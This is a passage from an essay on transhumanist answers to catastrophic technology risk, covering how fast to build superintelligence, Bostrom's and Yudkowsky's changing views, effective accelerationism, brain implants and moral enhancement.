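More also wanted restrictions to be proportionate to the probable harm, and wanted officials to set a date for reconsidering each one.

Drug regulation is the usual example of how precaution can do harm. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, cited an estimate that slow approval of medicines in the United States prevents about 5,000 casualties a year and causes between 20,000 and 120,000 by delaying useful drugs. A commenter objected that the estimate leaves out the bad drugs that nobody submits because they could never pass. The objection is fair, but More was right that officials get blamed for approving harmful drugs and seldom for delaying good ones.

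The principle works less well for irreversible harm. More told people to deal with immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible effects before temporary ones. Extinction through a machine that nobody has built yet is irreversible, but it is also distant and uncertain, so his criteria conflict. He also told people to prefer the measure with the highest expected value. That favours caution more often than he seems to have wanted, since a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. He let people discount harms they could adapt to, but this does not apply to extinction.

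The burden of proof is a bigger problem than the ranking. A harmful drug leaves patients and records, so either side can eventually prove its case. But if a technology's first failure would kill everyone, nobody can prove beforehand whether it is dangerous or safe, so whoever bears the burden of proof loses. The precautionary principle would forbid the technology and the proactionary principle would allow it, largely regardless of the evidence.

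### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom argued in 2002 that people should want superintelligence early, although he thought it could destroy them. If it is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people cannot avoid the risk forever. Once it exists, a friendly superintelligence could advise governments and design defences quickly, which would shorten the period of vulnerability to replicators. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. However, Bostrom allowed that someone who trusts uploads more than artificial minds might prefer to have nanotechnology first, since it would help with uploading.

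In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that developing superintelligence before nanotechnology could reduce the number of risks people must survive. If nanotechnology comes first, people must survive it and then superintelligence, whereas if superintelligence comes first and goes well, they may have to survive only that. He concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

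Those two instructions conflict, because care takes time. Suppose that other technologies carry a 2 per cent risk of destroying humanity each year until superintelligence arrives, and none afterwards. A careful project takes 20 years and a hasty one takes 5. The chance of a disaster before the machine is ready is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 per cent for the careful project, and

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10 per cent for the hasty one.

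If the carefully built machine itself carries a 10 per cent risk, people who choose it have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving both dangers. Haste gives them the same chance if the hastily built machine carries a risk of about 34 per cent. Haste is the better choice below that figure and the worse choice above it. In general the break-even risk is

x = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − r)^n,

where a is the risk from the carefully built machine, r is the yearly risk from everything else, and n is the number of years that haste saves.

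| Assumptions | Highest risk at which haste still pays |
| --- | --- |
| a = 10%, r = 2%, n = 15 years | 34% |
| Yearly risk of 0.2% | 13% |
| Yearly risk of 5% | 58% |
| Haste saves only 5 years | 19% |
| Careful machine carries a 1% risk | 27% |
| Careful machine carries a 50% risk | 63% |
| Superintelligence only halves the yearly risk | 23% |
| Superintelligence raises the yearly risk to 3% | Haste never pays |

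Each row after the first changes one assumption. The yearly risk matters most, and people know the least about it. If it is 0.2 per cent, almost any loss of care is too much.

The last two rows concern an easily missed assumption. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to develop advanced nanotechnology itself, along with weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. People would escape the second gamble only if the machine, or whoever controlled it, kept everyone else from misusing its inventions. An AI that could design replicators but not defend against them would make the danger arrive sooner, so a fast project would be worse than a slow one even if the AI itself did nothing wrong.

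The formula also gives a rule for when to stop waiting. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, people whose machine carries a 10 per cent risk should work on it for another year only if that would bring the risk below about 8.2 per cent. Binder (2021) analysed the same trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish people who want to survive should accept even larger risks. Making AI somewhat safer could therefore tempt such people to launch it sooner, and the total risk might not fall.

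### Yudkowsky's deadline

Yudkowsky held the most urgent version of this view. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described AI as the best candidate for creating greater-than-human intelligence and nanotechnology as the invention most likely to wipe out the human race. He wrote, "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." He feared war more than grey goo, and cited Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology and international security among the arguments that had convinced him.

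Yudkowsky set his deadline by estimating when each technology would arrive if nobody changed its pace and neither of the others came first. He estimated about 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading. He thought AI was the easiest to speed up, because money could readily buy progress in it, while uploading was too far off to come first. To arrive before nanotechnology, AI therefore had to come ten years early. When he announced the plan on 1 January 2000, he gave 2010 as the target, though the plan itself says that 2005 would be better.

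If nanotechnology came first anyway, he wanted people to have survival stations ready in space. He also wanted a design for a crude self-improving AI that could make up for its lack of intelligence with the enormous computing power nanotechnology would provide.

Yudkowsky's low estimate of humanity's chances explains why he wanted to hurry. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post about this period, quotes a 1999 message in which he gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it". Someone who believes that should welcome an AI with a 60 per cent chance of killing everyone, provided it arrives in time. Yudkowsky reached much the same conclusion, and said he was not being picky about what kind of Singularity he would accept.

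The deadline was wrong, since no assembler existed in 2010 and none exists in 2026. AI has come first without a crash programme. Rushing a superintelligence into existence by 2010 would have meant taking a 34 per cent risk to escape a danger that had not yet appeared. In the formula, n should count only the years in which people would have faced the other danger, and for nanotechnology that number was still zero by 2026.

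### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky grew up among people who loved technology. His father used to say that if the present system had existed a hundred years earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky recalls distrusting anyone who said technology had risks as well as benefits, because he suspected they wanted either applause or a ban. His first doubts came in 1997 or 1998, when he noticed other enthusiasts saying foolish things about how easy nanotechnology would be to manage. But he treated nanotechnology as an exception, and responded by wanting a different technology sooner.

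The *Plan to Singularity* (2000) says that supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI and evade any regulations that pass, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.

Yudkowsky became more cautious in the early 2000s, as he came to think that a machine would not be friendly unless its builders knew exactly how to make it so. In another 2008 essay, "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", he described realising that his early project could have destroyed the world if it had worked. He still did not look to governments. In a 2016 interview with the science journalist Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he imagined something like a Manhattan Project on an island, where researchers could work on AI without publishing their results. He doubted that any law could delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. By 2023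 he was calling for governments to halt the work worldwide, by force if necessary.

Yudkowsky consistently reasoned about speed by comparing the risk of building AI soon with the risk of waiting, but his estimates of both changed. Suppose superintelligence built now has a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone, and fifty years of work could bring this down to 50 per cent. Even with a 2 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes, waiting gives humanity an 18 per cent chance of survival instead of 5 per cent. The young Yudkowsky would have rejected those numbers, mainly because he did not think humanity had fifty years.

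This history counts somewhat against his later certainty, since he was also very sure in 1999. But he changed his mind against his own interests, after he had built an institute around the opposite plan. His most easily checked mistake, his predicted date for nanotechnology, had made him want to go faster.

### What delay costs

Waiting does harm, as More told Joy, even if no other technology threatens humanity. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure ageing, each year of delay would lead to many of those deaths.

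Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with a far larger loss. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. Bostrom supposed that an advanced civilisation could use each star's energy to perform 10^42 computing operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. The supercluster could then support 10^38 human lives every century, and each second of delay in settling it would lose about 10^29 potential lives. If only biological people count, with ten billion around each star, a second of delay still loses more than ten trillion.

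Bostrom concluded from this that safety should take priority over speed, although it looks like the strongest possible argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the supercluster stays usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1 per cent of its value, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a delay of ten million years to make humanity's survival one percentage point more likely. Any delay that people could cause would be far shorter, so in practice reducing the risk always matters more than avoiding delay.

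The satirical post about grey goo shows how such reasoning can go wrong. If the future could hold 10^52 lives, a 1 in 10^40 chance of saving it is worth a trillion lives. At $3,000 a life, donors should be willing to pay $3 quadrillion for that chance, and the post's author offers to accept $1 million a year. The same objection applies to any argument that multiplies a vast number by a made-up probability. Bostrom's comparison between speed and safety is less vulnerable because the vast number appears on both sides and cancels out.

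In 2026 he reached a very different answer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked what would be best for people who are already alive. He compared humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. Suppose that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

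(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The two papers differ because they count different people. One percentage point of extinction risk is an expected loss of about 82 million of the people now alive, which is how many die in sixteen months. If only the living matter and superintelligence would prevent every death, sixteen months is therefore roughly the longest delay worth accepting to reduce the risk by one percentage point. When all possible future people count, the same reduction is worth a delay of ten million years. *Astronomical Waste* anticipated the later paper by saying that someone concerned only with existing people would have to balance their deaths from old age against the risk of extinction, and should therefore put more weight on speed.

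Bostrom did not recommend launching at a risk of 97 per cent. His other models let people wait while safety research reduces the danger. In the simplest of them, the best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, people should launch at once. The answers for a starting risk of 50 per cent, from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, depend heavily on what else the model includes:

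| Yearly reduction in risk | Counting years of life equally | Discounting future years by 3% a year | Same discount, but life is twice as good after launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Launch now | Wait 29 years | Launch now |
| 10% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 6.7 years |
| 50% | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.2 years |

The models give fairly similar answers when research makes good progress, with a wait of a few years. If research makes little progress, the answer shifts between today and 2055 depending on how much people care about the distant future.

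The formula is also biased towards haste, because it assumes too many deaths in the early years. Bostrom gave everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, so that people would live 40 more years on average. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 1 in 130 of the population each year. The 40-year average is about right because most deaths come later, when today's young people grow old. The difference matters a great deal for short delays. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a best delay of eight months. With the real death rate, it gives about eleven years. The true figure is somewhat lower, since the population would age during the delay, but it is much nearer to eleven years than to eight months.

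People of different ages should also want different launch dates. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone who expects to live six more years should want an immediate launch, while someone who expects to live sixty more should want to wait almost thirteen years. Bostrom thinks a policy that gives priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

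Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each would pass the first test, because the average would be 42 years. Few people would compare that launch to an operation on a patient. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls both Bostrom's paper and a recent one by Amodei arguments for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

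The label "accelerated development" fits only part of Bostrom's paper. His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then perhaps pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers could then test the real system. He warns that a badly run pause could push the work into military programmes or become a permanent ban. He deliberately leaves future generations out of the analysis, and says that it does not by itself support any policy. The plan requires a developer who is able to stop when superintelligence is within reach, and Bostrom admits that in late-stage competition the leader may have only a few months to spare.

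### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which Buterin was responding to, began in 2022 among people who mostly posted on Twitter under pseudonyms. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that uses calculation to decide how to do good and had become a major funder of AI safety. E/acc's best-known founder called himself Beff Jezos. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and had since started the chip company Extropic.

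The founders argued from physics that matter tends to arrange itself into forms that capture and use more energy, that life and intelligence are such forms, and that people should follow this "will of the universe" by building ever larger and more intelligent civilisations. But a physical tendency is not in itself a reason to promote it, since tumours are also good at capturing energy. And if the universe were bound to produce more intelligence, there would be little need for a movement to help it.

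Much of the rest comes from the Extropians, as the name of Verdon's company, Extropic, suggests. Both movements expected people to spread into space, trusted markets more than planners, and disliked the precautionary principle. The Extropians around Max More chose the word "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down.

The Extropians wanted technology to help individuals live longer, think better and choose what to become, while the founders of e/acc cared more about the growth of civilisation as a whole. They wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence, which is closer to Moravec, who expected machines to replace us, than to More. The e/acc founders also dropped most of the Extropians' concern with safety. Even when he was attacking Joy, More called for preventive measures against rogue AI and supported fine-grained relinquishment.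 Leading e/acc advocates usually treated the fear of runaway AI as a fantasy or as an excuse for a few companies and governments to take control.

That last suspicion is the most serious part of their case, and Buterin shared it. Rules that only rich companies can afford to follow do protect those companies from competitors, but this does not show that the danger is imaginary.

In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen gave the movement a wider audience with his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and called deaths that an AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He did not weigh these deaths against the risk that AI could kill everyone, and he listed "existential risk" among the ideas he blamed for demoralising society. Bostrom is almost as impatient in places in his 2026 paper, but he assigns a probability to that risk and makes his conclusion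 depend on it.

Many people who added "e/acc" to their names probably cared little about thermodynamics and wanted fewer rules. That position has done well politically. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety, and later that year Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a campaign group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation.

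### Did the warnings speed up the danger?

People who were worried about superintelligence helped to start or finance three of the leading companies that are now trying to build it.

DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Legg considered AI the greatest risk of the century. Yudkowsky's writing had also alarmed Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who invested in DeepMind partly to have some influence over its safety.

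OpenAI followed in 2015. Elon Musk had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman wrote to Musk that year that people almost certainly could not stop AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which funded research on AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million in return for a seat on its board. Several OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round. Its founders argued that powerful AI was coming anyway, and that researchers had to work on the strongest models to learn how to make them safe.

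In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the events he listed fit what others have reported.

Yudkowsky's early *Plan to Singularity* calls for an AI industry that would attract private money and grow as fast as the web had, and lists "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley" among the things the project needed. By mid-2000 he thought a small private team might be enough without the industry. Such an industry did develop later, after he had stopped wanting it.

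It is harder to say how much difference the warnings made. The methods behind today's AI came mostly from elsewhere. A university group in Toronto showed in 2012 how well large neural networks could recognise images, researchers at Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and the chips came from the video game industry. Someone would very likely have put these together without Yudkowsky or Bostrom. But OpenAI committed to very large language models earlier and more heavily than its rivals, and the success of ChatGPT in late 2022 made them all hurry. The warnings may have brought powerful AI forward by a few years. They also led to most of the early research on controlling it, which might otherwise have started later.

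The founders' reasoning is the same as More's, but with a company in place of an open society. They argue that someone will build the machine, so it had better be someone careful. The weakness is also the same, since the careful newcomer adds to the competition. Suppose every existing company would build superintelligence with a 20 per cent risk of disaster, while a newcomer would do it with a 10 per cent risk and has one chance in three of finishing first. If nothing else changes, the newcomer lowers the overall risk to about 17 per cent. But if its arrival makes the others take less care, raising their risk to 25 per cent, the overall risk is 20 per cent, the same as without the newcomer.

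OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders had lost confidence in OpenAI. Nobody has measured how much each new company sped up the others. The founders had reason to underestimate this effect, because starting a company that they thought would protect the world also gave them money, influence and the most interesting work in their field. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down.

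## Improving human beings as a protection

The most distinctively transhumanist response to dangerous technologies is to change the people who hold them, which bans, shields and faster development do not do. Its supporters have proposed connecting human minds to machines, making people more intelligent, and making them more moral.

### Merging with machines

Moravec pictured robots as a separate species that would crowd people out. Kurzweil and More answered that no separate species has to arise if people steadily add computers to their own bodies and brains. In his reply to Joy for the Extropy Institute, More borrowed the business slogan "embrace and extend". He wrote that some dominant companies try to suppress disruptive inventions, but that Microsoft and Cisco had learned to adopt them and build on them. He thought the risk of runaway AI would be smaller the faster people absorbed advances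 in computing, both through implants and through economic ties between AI and human organisations.

The slogan was an unlucky choice. At Microsoft's antitrust trial in 1998, a witness testified that an executive had described the company's strategy as "embrace, extend, extinguish". In More's analogy, humanity is the company doing the absorbing, but it is usually the stronger party that absorbs the weaker.

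In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that superintelligence would reflect human values because it would be part of us. Two decades later, in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he still expected this to happen around 2045. Nanotechnology would connect the brain to layers of virtual neurons running on remote computers, giving people millions of times the computing power of their biological brains. He expected their thinking to improve quickly enough for them to adapt.

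By then the biological brain would be doing about a millionth of the computing, or less. A small part can still direct a large one. Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, points out that the human cortex, which does our planning, largely serves drives such as hunger and fear from older and smaller parts of the brain. He hopes a digital layer will serve the whole brain in the same way. But the cortex and these older parts evolved together, and neither can survive alone. A company would train the digital layer separately and would face the usual difficulty of giving a machine the right goal. The layer could also go on running without the brain.

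The brain is also slow. Suppose it can judge one proposal a second while the machine part makes a million decisions. The person can then review only one decision in a million and has to trust the machine with the rest. This is the gradual dependence Kaczynski described, but inside a single mind, where it would be harder to notice because the machine's conclusions might feel like the person's own thoughts.

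For some years after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone. Today's programs are so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing and is more likely to spoil a good move. If the same happens to thinking in general, anyone who wants the best results will leave the human brain out. Merging with machines would then prevent a separate species only if people also stopped one another from building machines that work alone.

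More wanted to avoid an "us-versus-them situation" with robots, but merging with machines could create one between people. Verdoux quotes an imaginary debate from Kurzweil's 2005 book in which Kurzweil tells the machine-breaker Ned Ludd that if he stays biological, "you won't be around for very long to influence the debate". People who refused implants would have reason to fear merged people, much the same reason More had to fear robots.

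### Brain implants in 2026

Brain–computer interfaces record brain signals and turn them into computer commands. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and in January 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. He can now move a cursor by thinking about it.

By November 2026 more than thirty people had taken part in Neuralink's studies. That month the company said American regulators had let it begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support a request to sell the device, as Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. China had already approved an implant made by the company Neuracle for clinical use in March. In *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, Chu (2026) calls this the first such approval in the world. In September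 Paradromics (2026), an American company, announced that a woman with motor neurone disease had used its implant to speak to her grandchildren by phone in words she chose herself. Alexander (2026) writes in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that the leading companies still need long-term evidence that their devices are safe and useful.

None of these medical devices makes a healthy person think better. In 2024 Arbaugh's implant let him send about eight bits of information a second, slightly fewer than Neuralink's engineers managed with a mouse.

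The implant has 1,024 electrodes, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If the number of electrodes doubled every year from 2024, it would match the number of neurons by about 2050. But in 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled only about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, reaching one electrode per neuron would take nearly two centuries. A useful merger might need far fewer connections, though nobody knows how many.

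### Walker's ship of fools

Mark Walker defended a broader programme in his essay "Ship of Fools" (2009). He wanted to create posthumans who are wiser and more virtuous than we are. First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?* quotes his thesis that this may be a very dangerous experiment, but "it is even more dangerous not to attempt it". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. New technologies, above all genetic engineering, are giving more and more people the means to end civilisation.
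2. Disaster would come from stupidity, which causes accidents, or from viciousness, which causes attacks.
3. People can give up the technologies, develop them while leaving human nature alone, or use them to create posthumans.
4. Giving them up would mean destroying all the tools and knowledge everywhere, which no country would do without assurance that the others were doing it too.
5. Developing them while leaving human nature alone puts the same weapons in the hands of the same foolish and vicious people.
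6. Posthumans would be less foolish and less vicious, and could do little more harm than we can, because we have "almost hit the wall in our capacity for evil".

Therefore creating posthumans is the best bet against extinction.

The list of options leaves out safeguards, building defences before the dangerous machines, and limiting only the most dangerous machines, all of which unaltered people could do. Walker also rejects relinquishment because it could not make us completely immune to the danger, a standard posthumans would not meet either.

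The New Atlantis, an American journal critical of transhumanism, objects that Walker's argument is close to a tautology, because if the project produces wiser and more virtuous beings, they will of course act more wisely and virtuously. The objection is fair, because Walker compares the success of his own plan with the likely failure of the others. A real attempt might raise intelligence but not virtue, which would make a vicious person more likely to succeed.

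The New Atlantis also doubts that we would recognise posthuman virtue, just as a cat does not recognise that its owner is helping it by feeding it less. It does not accept that human evil is near its limit either, since neuroscience may open new ways to cause pain. Even if nothing is worse than killing everyone, people could become much more capable of doing it.

Walker's title recalls Plato's story of a ship whose quarrelling sailors ignore the one man who can navigate. In a passage that Verdoux quotes, Walker calls posthumans the best candidates to lead civilisation, but the argument does not explain why other people would let them lead, a problem that Plato's story illustrates. A reader commenting on the New Atlantis article asked why the most intelligent, wise and good people do not run the world already, and why they would be more likely to if they were engineered. Posthumans who took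 control without consent would be the unaccountable rulers that other transhumanists feared.

### Making people more moral

More had also wanted people to use technology to "debug human nature". He thought that people able to refine their own emotions could resist the corruption that comes with power. Eight years later the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu went much further, arguing that moral enhancement was urgent and that greater intelligence without it would make mass harm easier. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, restated the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

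1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do equally great good.
2. Science is giving the means of mass harm to more and more people, and cognitive enhancement would speed science up.
3. In a huge population, a few people will want to use those means.
4. Our moral feelings evolved in small groups with simple tools, and education alone will probably not improve them enough.

Therefore researchers should look for drugs, genetic changes or other biological means of making people more moral.

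The first premise explains why enhanced intelligence would not help both sides equally. Almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save that many in a day. Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards to stand but falls if someone removes one. They call an act that ends all worthwhile life on Earth for ever "Ultimate Harm". Nobody can do an equal good, because nobody can guarantee that such life will continue for ever.

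The bioethicist John Harris called the premise "totally implausible". He argued that if a madman can destroy the world in an instant, someone else can save it just as fast by killing him. Persson and Savulescu answered that the rescuer would save the world only until the next madman appeared. They are right, and their answer provides some of the support that was missing from Bostrom's claim that attack is easier than defence.

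Harris also objected that putting moral enhancement first would delay research that saves lives. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that it would delay moral enhancement too, since scientists must first discover how to do it. Persson and Savulescu say they want both cognitive and moral enhancement, with some of the faster research going towards better morals. They also accept that incompetence is as great a threat as malice, so moral enhancement would not be enough by itself.

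### Freedom, feasibility and refusal

Harris thinks goodness is worth little unless people are free to be bad, an idea he takes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. Persson and Savulescu tested this with an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that reads people's intentions and stops only those who decide to do something atrocious. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that people would keep most of their freedom and that sparing the victims justifies the loss. Harris (2016) replied in *Moral Blindness* by asking whether anything can count as moral enhancement if people can no longer choose to try to be good.

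This objection raises a good question about the meaning of the word, but it is a weak defence of anyone's freedom to kill everybody. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, notes that critics still have to explain why the freedom to do wrong matters more than the good behaviour given up for it. A more practical problem is that the God Machine would have to be a computer of superhuman ability that watches every mind on Earth and never misuses its power, so people could build it safely only after solving the problem of controlling AI.

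Feasibility is a greater obstacle. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, argued that the only reliable methods are upbringing, education and improvements to thinking in general. The evidence since then mostly supports him. In 2005 researchers reported that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting, but a larger study in 2020 did not confirm the effect. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* finds that stimulating the brain changes particular capacities, and not always for the better. More empathy, for instance, may make people kinder to their own group but harsher towards outsiders, which would be especially dangerous in a world with assemblers.

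Even a perfect treatment would have to reach the right people. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* explains that Persson and Savulescu at first wanted to make moral bioenhancement compulsory for everyone, because the people most likely to cause Ultimate Harm are the least likely to volunteer. They have since moved away from that position.

The earlier example of 1,000 groups that together carry a yearly risk of about 9.5 per cent shows the difficulty. If the risk is spread evenly and 990 groups accept a perfect treatment, the yearly risk falls to 0.1 per cent. But if ten groups carry nine-tenths of the risk and those ten refuse, the yearly risk is still about 8.6 per cent, although the other 990 groups have become harmless.

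Compulsion would create another danger. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014) points out that if people are as flawed as the argument assumes, flawed people will also design the programme. Flawed people can still make improvements, as they did when they abolished slavery, but the objection is a strong reason not to let a government decide whose morals need treatment. Soviet psychiatrists, for example, diagnosed dissidents with a form of schizophrenia and confined them to hospitals.

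Voluntary enhancement might do more to reduce arms races than terrorism, because terrorists are outliers, while arms races depend partly on how ordinary voters and officials feel about a rival. Persson and Savulescu later stressed that morality has to become much more demanding in a world where people affect distant strangers for centuries. If a treatment made citizens on both sides care more about foreigners, it would reduce the hostility that makes racing teams take risks, even if some people refused it. If only one side took it, that side might become easier to attack.

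### Could any of these arrive in time?

| Proposal | Position in 2026 | What would take longest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merging with machines | Implants help a few paralysed people control computers | Connecting far more neurons, then operating on millions of healthy people |
| Greater intelligence | Embryo selection may add a few IQ points | Waiting for the children to grow up |
| Moral enhancement | No treatment is known to work reliably | Finding one, then persuading nearly everyone to take it |

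Kurzweil's own dates are a problem for his plan. According to the jacket of his 2024 book, AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s, but people will be able to connect their brains directly to it only by 2045. If both forecasts are right, people could spend five to fifteen years alongside superintelligent machines before they could merge with them. The weaker merger that More described, between AI and human organisations, is already happening, but it does not make people better able to understand what the machines are doing.

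Genetic enhancement is slower still. A study in 2019 estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos with the genetic tests of the time would add about 2.5 IQ points. Some companies now claim larger gains, but a child conceived in late 2026 will not turn 25 until 2052. A drug that improved moral behaviour could in principle work within weeks of its approval, which would make moral enhancement the fastest of the three. But new medicines usually take ten years or more to develop, and nobody has a promising candidate.

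Such delays matter more when the danger is greater. If a protection takes 25 years and the risk of extinction is 2 per cent a year, the chance that extinction comes first is about 40 per cent. At 0.2 per cent a year, it is about 5 per cent. Enhancement is therefore a more reasonable plan against assemblers, which still seem distant, than against superintelligence.

AI might bring human enhancement sooner by speeding up biology and neuroscience. But if people need a superintelligence to design a brain interface, the interface cannot protect them from that superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by proposing an international halt to AI development first. They suggest that during the halt, people could use biotechnology to become intelligent enough to work out how to build AI safely. Under this plan, enhancement would protect people only if the halt held, perhaps for decades.
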